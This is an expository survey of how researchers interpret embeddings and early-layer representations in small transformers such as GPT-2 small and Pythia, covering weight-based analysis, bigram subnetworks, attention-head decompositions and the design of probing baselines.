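# Interpretability of base-level representations in small transformer models

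## What base-level representations are, and what it means to read them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Everything the network computes in between, layer by layer, is a vector, a long list of numbers that nobody designed by hand. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what these vectors represent. Its mechanistic branch, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies how a network's internal activations and learned parameters relate to its behaviour, while other approaches look only at inputs and outputs.

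A base-level representation is what a model holds in its embeddings (the vectors that stand for pieces of text as they enter) and in roughly the first third of its layers. The term is unrelated to "base models", which are models trained only on next-word prediction. The vectors in this part of the network are still close to individual words, which makes some kinds of reading easy, but other kinds are hard.

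### From a sentence to the end of the second layer

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Before it processes a sentence such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", a tokenizer, a fixed program outside the network, cuts the text into tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, including common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. This sentence becomes eight tokens, one for each word and one each for the comma and the full stop. The space before a word is part of that word's token. The tokenizer would split a rarer word into two or more tokens.

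The network then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, that matrix has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers. These 38 million or so numbers make up nearly a third of the model's 124 million parameters. (The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, lists the model as having 80 million parameters, which is roughly the total without the embeddings.) The row for "Monday" is the same in every sentence, so at this stage the vector cannot reflect anything about trains.

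Word order enters GPT-2 through another table, with one learned vector for each position in the text. The network adds the two:

$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $p_i$ is the position vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, gives this formula and adds that newer models typically use rotary position embeddings instead. These act inside the attention step, so the starting vector represents only the token. Yedidia found that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, a result that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) cite in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

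The sentence is now an 8 by 768 array of numbers, and it keeps that shape through every layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, which is the vector at each token position. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from an attention block and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP.

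Attention moves information between positions. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel on a normalized copy of the stream (the network subtracts the mean of each vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift). For the token "train", a head multiplies the vector by a 768-by-64 matrix to get a query. It computes a key in the same way for every position from "On" up to "train" itself. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of 64, goes through a softmax function, which turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head's output is then a weighted sum over those positions:

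$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies over. The full stop contributes nothing to "train", because it comes later. No other step in the network carries information from one token to another.

The MLP works on each position by itself. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and maps the result back to 768. After two layers the vector at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum, with $A$ for what attention added and $M$ for what the MLP added:

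$$x_i^2 = x_i^0 + A_i^1 + M_i^1 + A_i^2 + M_i^2$$

The original embedding is still one of the terms, but the vector at "train" may now also contain information about missing, "her", or Monday. In GPT-2 small, ten more layers follow, then a last normalization and the unembedding, a matrix of 768 by about 50,000 that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### Which layers count

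In GPT-2 small, the first third means the embeddings and the first four layers. Two unrelated findings put the boundary at about that depth. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that detokenization, in which early layers combine word pieces into a representation of the whole word, was concentrated in the first 6 to 30% of layers across twelve models. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, reports that translating a model's vectors into words usually gives noise in about the first third of the layers and coherent concepts in the middle. The boundary is still a convention, because GPT-2 small need not change abruptly between its fourth and fifth layers, and in a model with one or two layers the whole network is close to the input.

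A warning about numbering: many researchers, Busigin and Pinter among them, count layers from zero, so that "layer 1" is the second layer.

### The small models

"Small" here means anything from a single layer up to about two billion parameters. Researchers train the smallest models only to study how they work. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes one with twelve tokens (the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign), eight positions, and two-dimensional embeddings, which can all be shown on a scatter plot. After training, the six even numbers are spread out at the top of the plot, the five odd numbers are clustered in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. The position vectors are arranged in order from first to last. This geometry suits the task, which depends on finding the most recent even number. The model has to distinguish the even numbers from one another and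 track how far back each one is, but it doesn't have to distinguish between the odd numbers.

Models with one or two layers of attention and no MLPs are almost as tractable. Ferrando and colleagues show why with a simplified two-layer case, in which each layer has one head and the head is nothing but its matrix $W_{OV}$. The output then splits into four terms:

$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_{OV}^1W_U + xW_{OV}^2W_U + xW_{OV}^1W_{OV}^2W_U$$

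with $W_U$ for the unembedding. A researcher can multiply out each term, for every token in the vocabulary, into a table of how far each input token raises the score of each output token. The MLPs in ordinary models break this neat decomposition.

Models trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple synthetic children's stories that Eldan and Li released in 2023, are one step up. Some have only one or two layers and a few million parameters and still produce passable childish English. Researchers also use the corpus to test theory. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) restricted it to its 3,000 most frequent words, trained a three-layer attention model on it, and compared the attention weights with those its theory predicted. At a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between them (1 means the same direction) never fell below 0.999, and nobody has shown a comparable match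 for GPT-2.

Most of the evidence, though, comes from GPT-2 and Pythia. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia family of models for research on interpretability and on how knowledge develops during training. The sizes below come from an online *Model Selection Guide* and EleutherAI's documentation, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Layers in the first third |
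|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 768 | 4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | 8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 512 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 768 | 4 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 8 |

Researchers use these small models mostly for practical reasons. The weights are public, which an analysis of the internals requires. GPT-2 small needs about a gigabyte of memory and runs quickly even without a graphics card, and LensLapse, a demonstration tool, runs twenty training checkpoints each of Pythia-14M, 70M and 160M inside a web browser. Pythia's training text is also public, so researchers can follow a representation back through training, which they can't do with GPT-2 because OpenAI released no intermediate checkpoints. Researchers also use these models out of habit, since building on existing work takes less effort than starting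 elsewhere. For GPT-2 small alone, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of what researchers have found inside models, lists at least six separate sets of sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts).

A drawback of using GPT-2 is its old design, which has learned position vectors, while most current models have rotary ones. Busigin and Pinter found that their models with learned position vectors needed five to ten layers to assemble a split word, while their rotary models needed one to five. Findings about GPT-2's first layers may therefore reflect how it handles positions.

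### What "readable" can mean

Inspecting the 768 numbers one by one is pointless. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model with different numbers.

Most methods assume that a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this assumption, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and its projection onto one of them measures how strongly that feature is present. The assumption has known exceptions. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in calendar order around a circle, which no single direction can capture because a circle takes two dimensions.

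Given some direction, or some circle, people mean at least three different things when they call it readable.

Researchers who say that a model represents a property may mean that the property is decodable from the model's activations. To test this, a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the property and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that the probe can extract. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand.

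They may mean that someone can name the direction by looking at the inputs it responds to most strongly and seeing what they have in common. Nowadays a language model often does this. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for direction number 14,492 in a sparse autoencoder for layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "specific numerical values", and GPT-4o mini gave a similar label that also mentions weights, counts and measures. The two labels agree, but neither has a score, so the page doesn't show how well either one predicts when the direction responds.

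Or they may mean that the content is verbalizable, held in a form that the model is disposed to put into words. The usual test is to apply the model's unembedding to an intermediate activation and see which tokens score highest. This needs no labels, but it can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary.

A representation can easily be readable by one test and not by another. For example, a direction might respond to the second half of a split word. A probe could find it, and a person could name it after reading a page of examples. But no token in the vocabulary means "second half of a split word", so the unembedding would return a list of largely unrelated tokens, and anyone relying on that test alone would conclude that the direction represents nothing.

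Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly that direction. The closest measurement comes from Busigin and Pinter, who artificially split ordinary words, recorded which ones Llama 2 7B (a larger model, with 32 layers) put back together, and took the difference between the average activations of the successes and the failures. At layer 2, this direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The figure is somewhat inflated because they kept only the top and bottom fifths of the words, but the outcome is still clearly decodable. Their experiments don't show whether the model uses this direction, because the interventions swapped the outputs of whole components between runs and never the direction by itself.

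The causal question, whether the model uses the information found, applies to all three kinds of reading. Answering it requires changing the activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, while steering pushes the activation along a chosen direction. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that a property is present but not that the model uses it.

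The weekday circle in GPT-2 small, which appears at layer 7 and so a little beyond the base level, is about as easy to name as any representation in this literature. Yet when Engels and colleagues gave GPT-2 weekday sums such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, where guessing would get 7. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have the same circle, got 31 and 29. In the early layers of those two models, moving the activation to another point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole vector, so the larger models use the circle for this task. GPT-2 does not appear to use it, at least on this task.

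Even in the larger models, it is easy to read too much into the shape of a representation. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday on the circle of weekdays than "very early on Monday", which suggests that position on the circle also encodes the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the shift is real but small, at most about 6 degrees when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of similar size. They then gave the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the weekday's activation along the circle towards the next or previous day. This hardly changed the predicted hour. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference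 between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model does represent and use the time of day, but along a direction almost at right angles to the one the circle suggested.

A model may encode information in early layers but not use it until later. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise. Patching activations between 48 pairs of runs left 97% of the five most probable next tokens in place at the first layers, but only about 67% at layer 32. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the full next-token distributions differed by only around $10^{-8}$, which is hard to reconcile with a third of the top five changing. A null result would not be conclusive either. Barez and colleagues point out that if removing a piece of information leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may have a second copy of it or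 another route to the same answer.

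## What the weights alone show

Probing, patching and steering all require running the model on some text, and the results depend on which text is used. But the weights stay fixed once training ends, and a researcher can multiply them together without giving the model any input, so the products are the same for every input. This analysis works best at the bottom of the network, where the incoming vectors come from a finite list, the embedding matrix.

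### A model with no layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start with a transformer that has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it by the unembedding:

$$\text{scores}(t) = W_E[t]\,W_U$$

In a zero-layer transformer, earlier tokens cannot affect the output, so the model can at best store bigram statistics, meaning the probability of each next token given the current one. Training pushes each entry of the product $W_E W_U$ towards the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant for each row, which the softmax removes.

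Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat" and "saw", in that order, and the embeddings have two dimensions. With invented numbers:

$$W_E W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows stand for the current word and columns for the next one. The softmax turns the first row into probabilities of about 2% for "the", 87% for "cat" and 12% for "saw". After "cat" the model gives "saw" 87%, and after "saw" it gives "the" 91%, so it would mostly write "the cat saw the cat saw". After "the" it would give "cat" 87% whatever the earlier words were. The nine numbers on the right describe the model completely.

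The embedding of "the", (2, 0), points the same way as the unembedding of "cat", (1, 0), because "cat" is what usually follows "the". So despite its name, the unembedding does not undo the embedding, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table of bigram statistics would have about 2.5 billion entries. They are all computed through 768 dimensions, so the table can only approximate the true statistics. The same product of the embedding and unembedding matrices appears as one term, the direct path, in every larger transformer, where it tends to hold what general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

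GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If we ignore normalization, its direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Anything GPT-2 has learned about their order must therefore be in its layers.

### Where to look and what to copy

With one attention layer and no MLP, the output is the direct path plus one term for each head. Setting aside position and normalization, Elhage and colleagues show that a head's term depends on two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

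$$\text{where to look: } W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top \qquad\quad \text{what to copy: } W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the query matrix times the transposed key matrix. An entry in the first table is the raw score that determines how much the current token attends to an earlier one. An entry in the second is the amount by which an earlier token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token if the head attends fully to that earlier token. One can study the tables separately because the output is a linear function of the tokens once the attention weights are fixed.

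Reading across both tables gives skip-trigrams, which are patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, with any amount of text between the first two. Examples are "keep … in mind" and "Israel", then later "K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Some of these patterns come from the tokenizer. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph", so even a single layer can crudely handle split words.

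The split into two tables also causes errors. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "keep" when the current token is "in" and 0.6 when it is "at", and that copying from "keep" adds 3 to "mind" and 2 to "bay". After "keep … in", the head adds 2.4 to "mind" and 1.6 to "bay". After "keep … at", it adds 1.8 to "mind" and 1.2 to "bay", although "keep at mind" is wrong. The head cannot favour "mind" after one preposition and "bay" after the other, because the second table does not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and report that they are very common in the expanded weights. They did not measure how much the bugs harm the model's performance.

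Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's score. Elhage and colleagues counted these heads using the eigenvalues of each head's what-to-copy table. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores, but it agreed with what the researchers found by inspecting the tables by hand.

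Whether this counts as understanding the model depends partly on what "understanding" means. Twelve heads with two tables each have about 60 billion entries in total. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a large database, where how a query works is fully known but nobody can keep all the contents in mind. Individual entries can also mislead, because a head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

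### GPT-2's first attention layer

The models in that work were built for study, and their authors left out MLPs. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, applied the same idea to the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, with its position vectors and its normalization (LayerNorm) included. Before the softmax, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one head splits into six terms:

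$$\frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ is its position vector, and $W$ is the head's $W_{QK}$ with the fixed parts of LayerNorm multiplied in. LayerNorm divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $e + p$. The vector $b$ comes from a bias that GPT-2 adds to its queries. The first four terms compare the two tokens by content, position, or a mixture of both. The last two raise or lower the earlier token's score based on that token alone.

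The first term, which compares one token with another, is the most directly relevant to split words. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the second half of a word and ranked all 50,257 tokens as candidates for the first half. For "tarian", the top candidate in head 4 was "Liber". For "iens", head 7 (counting from zero) ranked " sap" first and "Al" second, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head paired "Einstein" with "Albert" and "Korea" with "North" and "South". Its top eight candidates for "chloride" included aluminum, copper, vinyl and sodium.

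These are chosen examples, so Kamoda and colleagues also scored each head over the whole vocabulary. They counted adjacent pairs of tokens in OpenWebText, a public corpus of web pages, and tested whether the first term ranks the tokens that often precede a given token above the rest. The average AUROC was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6, and five more heads fell between 0.55 and 0.73. Four heads scored below 0.5: head 8 at 0.44, heads 1 and 9 at 0.40, and head 5 at 0.29. Head 1 scored low because it ranks identical pairs of tokens highest, and few words consist of the same piece twice.

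The average scores hide variation between individual pairs. Head 4 scores only 0.69 overall but finds "Liber", and head 1 still ranks "Barack" third among all possible partners of "Obama". The AUROC also measures something broader than the word "detokenization" suggests. A high score shows that a head's weights favour common neighbours, which include the halves of split words but also very frequent pairs such as "of the" that need no assembling.

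Assembling a word also requires attention to stay close to the current token, and two of the position terms account for this. The term $b\,p_j^\top$ rises almost linearly with position. Since a token cannot attend to later tokens, this term is always highest for the tokens just before it. The term $p_i W p_j^\top$ oscillates but also peaks near the current token. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the oscillation almost vanished and the weight fell on the last few tokens. GPT-2 learned this preference for nearby tokens from data, while some newer architectures have it built in.

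Earlier weight analyses mostly ignored LayerNorm's division by $\sigma$, but it has a visible effect in GPT-2. The vector for the first position has a far higher variance than the others. The raw position score there is negative, and dividing it by a large $\sigma$ brings it close to zero, so the first token of any text gets an exceptionally high score. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because a head can put its weight there when nothing else is relevant. In long texts, nearby tokens score higher than the first token. LayerNorm also evens out the lengths of the token embeddings, which vary more for rare tokens, but the embeddings still carry information about frequency. In head 7, the term $b\,e_j^\top$ has a rank correlation of −0.68 with how common a token is, so this head favours rare tokens regardless of the current token.

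### Bigrams in models that have MLPs

The bigram table fully describes a model with no layers. In an ordinary model, the layers also contribute to the bigram statistics, and two groups have tried to extract that contribution.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues extract a bigram table from a model's weights using a relative of the Taylor series. Because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values on each part, they approximate it with a weighted sum of polynomials, one centred on each part, and keep track of the remainder. Repeating this at every block turns the network into a sum of separate paths from input to output. To get the bigram table, they keep only the paths that skip attention and evaluate them for every token in the vocabulary, which requires no text.

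Most of Chen and colleagues' results come from models of about seven billion parameters, well above the small range. In OLMo-7B, the strongest bigrams at the start of training were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Sensible ones such as "at least" replaced them, and the top ten settled after about 200,000 of 555,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also labelled single components by the patterns on their paths, then tested the labels by removing the components. Removing an MLP in Llama-2-7B that seemed to add "-ing" lowered the relevant score by 14.6, while removing an "-ing" MLP in OLMo-7B lowered it by 0.58. For heads in OLMo-7B's first attention layer, the drops were tiny, from 0.157 for one that seemed to handle mathematical notation down to 0.0001 for one associated with phrases like "into account". Part of the reason may be that the labels came from only a few of the many paths through each component,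 but a drop of 0.0001 is still hardly evidence that the head matters for that phrase.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied smaller models, Pythia from 70M to 1B and GPT-2 from small to large. They froze the weights and trained a mask that sets most of them to zero, so that the remaining weights reproduce bigram probabilities. They left the embeddings, unembeddings and normalization parameters unmasked. Training the mask requires text, so the method does not use the weights alone, but its result is a claim about which weights store bigram knowledge.

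In every model, the best masked version's surprisals (negative log-probabilities) had a correlation of at least 0.96 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the complete models. About 10 million weights were enough to match the bigram model this closely, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, keeping 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave a correlation of 0.959. The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP, the part of the base level that Elhage and colleagues had left out.

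Removing these weights from the full model left it repeating one frequent token. Its loss rose about as much as when Chang and Bergen removed a slightly larger set that they had selected to preserve the model's own predictions. Removing a random set of the same size, with the same distribution across layers, had almost no effect.

They also measured how far the activations at each layer would have to rotate to reach the current token's embedding, and how far to reach the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46 degrees. The masked version showed the same pattern. After the first layer, the vector at "Barack" has therefore already moved some way from representing "Barack" towards representing what is likely to come next.

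However, masks trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B also concentrated in the first MLP, and masks in random models could reach high correlations, particularly when Chang and Bergen supplied trained embeddings. The location may therefore be partly due to the architecture and the masking procedure. They reply that correlations were lower before training and that the removal experiments show the trained model depends on these weights. The second point seems stronger to me.

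### Directions inside a single head

A table with 2.5 billion entries is too large to read, so some researchers look for a few important directions in $W_{QK}$ instead. In GPT-2 small this matrix is 768 by 768, but it passes through a 64-dimensional head, so a singular value decomposition breaks it into at most 64 pairs of directions:

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

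A term is large when the current token's vector points along $u_k$ and the earlier token's vector points along $v_k$. The singular value $s_k$ sets how much this match counts. Several groups had noticed that these directions often seem to correspond to features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why.

One paper describes a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head trained to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the current token and another in the earlier one. After training, the head had a single large singular value, whose two directions lined up with the two features. The paper also proves that the alignment is exact when the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they overlap only a little.

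Nobody knows the true features of Pythia-160M or GPT-2, so for those models Franco and colleagues could only test whether a few pairs explain why a head attends to a given token, as they should if the directions match features. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the Pythia heads known to take part in this task, one to four pairs were typically enough. This was no longer true when they rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values. The result supports the idea that the directions match features, but it does not show that any particular direction stands for any particular feature.

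The test also required activations. The pairs that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values, so someone working from the weights alone would naturally start with the largest and miss the directions that mattered for these sentences.

### Where the multiplication stops

MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's non-embedding parameters. For the first MLP, one can multiply the weights to calculate how strongly each token's embedding pushes each neuron, and how a neuron's output would change each score along the direct route. But the neuron's nonlinearity acts on the sum of all the pushes, so the separate contributions don't add up to the output. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP neurons, except for those about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

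Normalization also limits what the weights alone can show after GPT-2's first attention layer. In that layer, the normalization factor $\sigma$ depends only on the token and its position, so about 51 million values (50,257 tokens times 1,024 positions) cover every case. After that layer, the residual stream contains information from earlier tokens, so $\sigma$ depends on the whole text so far. Elhage and colleagues treat $\sigma$ as a variable weight on each path. The direction of a path's contribution can still be read from the weights, but the sizes of different paths' contributions are hard to compare.

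The number of paths is another difficulty. At each layer a signal can skip attention or pass through one of 12 heads, so the first four layers of GPT-2 small allow 13⁴, or 28,561, paths through attention alone. In Chen and colleagues' full expansion, the number of paths doubles with every attention or MLP block, reaching about 17 million for GPT-2 small's 24 blocks. Many paths may be negligible. Elhage and colleagues found that in a two-layer model, signals that passed through two heads in a row made little difference to the loss.

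Heads can also interact by changing which positions later heads attend to. In the same two-layer model, a first-layer head copies information about the previous token into each position. Some second-layer heads, called induction heads, use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. A first-layer representation may thus mainly affect a later head's attention, and this effect would not appear in the table of its direct effects on the output.

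Elhage and colleagues measured these interactions from the weights, but after publication they found that a bug in their software had made the interactions look rarer than they were. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several preceding tokens. Their account of induction heads still held, in part because they had also run the model on random tokens repeated three times and seen that the heads detected the repeats.

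### From weights to real text

A weight-only result is exact about the term it describes, and it covers inputs that no test set would include. For example, the weights show that one head raises the probability of "keep at mind", a phrase few people would think to check. The weights do not show whether the term is large compared with the others on text that people write.

Kamoda and colleagues checked this for position 500 in OpenWebText. The average attention roughly matched the prediction from the two position terms in head 7, but not in head 1. They attribute the difference to the token-token term, whose scores in head 1 range from about −50 to over 100, while the position term stays between −40 and 0.

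Their finding about "Liber" and "tarian" also shows only where the head attends, not what it copies or whether any later vector stands for "Libertarian". Showing that would require interventions like those Busigin and Pinter carried out. Kamoda and colleagues add that a model should combine neighbouring tokens only when they belong together, since most words are already single tokens. They say they have not found the weights that switch the process off.

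Further training can change a model's behaviour while barely changing the bigrams extracted from its weights. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had been trained further on human feedback. The original scored 21.25 on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and the chat version scored 0. The total probability of toxic bigrams extracted from the weights fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With unprovocative prompts, the chat model produced toxic text 23% of the time and the original 38%. With the most provocative prompts, the figures were 84% and 88%. The bigram table was a poor guide to what the chat model usually wrote, but it was consistent with the model's output on the most provocative prompts. This evidence comes from one pair of models and one list of toxic keywords, and both models are larger than any in the small range.

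## What probes find in the first layers

Multiplying out the weights stops working once a nonlinear function acts on a sum. A probe avoids this problem because it starts from activations the model has already computed. But the probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may come from what it learned in its own training rather than from what the network represents.

### How a probe works

To test whether a layer represents part of speech, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, records the vector at each word, and pairs it with a label such as noun or verb. The model's weights stay frozen. A linear probe turns each vector $h$ into a probability for every label:

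$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

With 45 labels and GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, $A$ and $b$ contain 34,605 numbers. Training adjusts them to minimize the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The researcher then reports the probe's accuracy on sentences held out from training.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If 30% of the words are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" scores 30%. Barez and colleagues recommend a tougher baseline, which is the same probe trained on activations from a network with random weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. A linear probe predicted part of speech from ELMo's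 first layer with 97.2% accuracy. When they replaced the trained layers with untrained ones but kept ELMo's word embeddings, a linear probe still scored 96.3%.

### Labels the model cannot know

A probe can score well by memorizing words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" for the embedding of "walk", without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

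Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize. They give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and storing its label.

Suppose each word is randomly assigned one of two labels, and 90 of the 100 words in a test text also occurred in the probe's training text. A strong probe that has memorized the labels of all the familiar words gets those 90 right and guesses half of the other 10 correctly, for a score of 95%. A weaker probe that could memorize only half of the familiar words gets 45 right and guesses half of the other 55 correctly, for 72.5%. If both probes score 97% on real parts of speech, the strong probe does only 2 points better than it did on the random labels,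 while the weak probe does 24.5 points better. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity.

Their results on ELMo's first layer were close to these invented numbers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

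The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the random one. It also made some errors that the linear probe mostly avoided, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected plural endings and proper nouns separately and combined the two itself. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help.

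*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the activations contain the word's identity, which is all a control task requires. Selectivity thus depends on how accessible word identity is in a layer as well as on how powerful the probe is.

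### The token-identity baseline

The difference between decoding a property and showing that the model computed it matters most at the bottom of the network. Before GPT-2 adds the position vector, the embedding contains only the token's identity. A lookup table with 50,257 entries, one for each token, could therefore supply any property that the token determines, such as its first letter, length, or usual part of speech. Decoding such a property from the embedding does not show that the model has computed anything.

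A fair baseline for probes on early layers is a table that maps each token to its most common label in the training text. If "train" is a noun in 80 of 100 sentences and a verb in the rest, the table labels it correctly 80% of the time. A probe on the embedding can do no better, because its input is the same in all 100 sentences. If a probe on the third layer gets 95%, the additional 15 points must come from context.

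A linear probe with 769 parameters can typically fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels for only about 1,500 tokens, while a lookup table can fit them for the whole vocabulary. If the probe separates the whole vocabulary by some property, the arrangement of the embeddings probably reflects that property. The best test is to evaluate the probe on tokens excluded from its training data. Holding out sentences is not enough, because the same tokens occur in both the training and test sets.

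Pythia's design provides a natural token-only baseline for probes. Its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the first MLP reads the embedding before attention has added anything. Anything a probe finds in that MLP's neurons must therefore depend only on the current token.

### Spelling, digits and position

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 features. Eleven of these describe the token's own text, such as whether it contains a capital letter, is all digits, or begins with a space. The labels for these eleven came from matching patterns in the token's text, so a lookup table from tokens to labels would get every one right.

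Gurnee and colleagues also probed for particular prefixes and suffixes. A probe with access to many neurons was fairly accurate, but no small group of neurons was enough. They suggest that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons because the embedding already contains this information. A language model receives each token as a number, not as letters, so any spelling information in its embeddings must come from how the tokens are used in the training text. Detecting a suffix is much easier than listing a token's letters in order.

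The digit features are similarly coarse. A probe that separates tokens with digits from those without doesn't show whether the model places 42 close to 43. Gurnee and colleagues studied only yes-or-no features and were not confident that their findings would carry over to continuous quantities.

The architecture determines whether a probe can find a token's position in the starting vectors. GPT-2's starting vectors include a position vector, so finding position there mainly confirms that the model received it. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which apply position only inside attention, so a position probe must fail on its starting vectors. If a probe succeeds at a later layer, attention must have supplied the information.

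### Does grammar appear before meaning?

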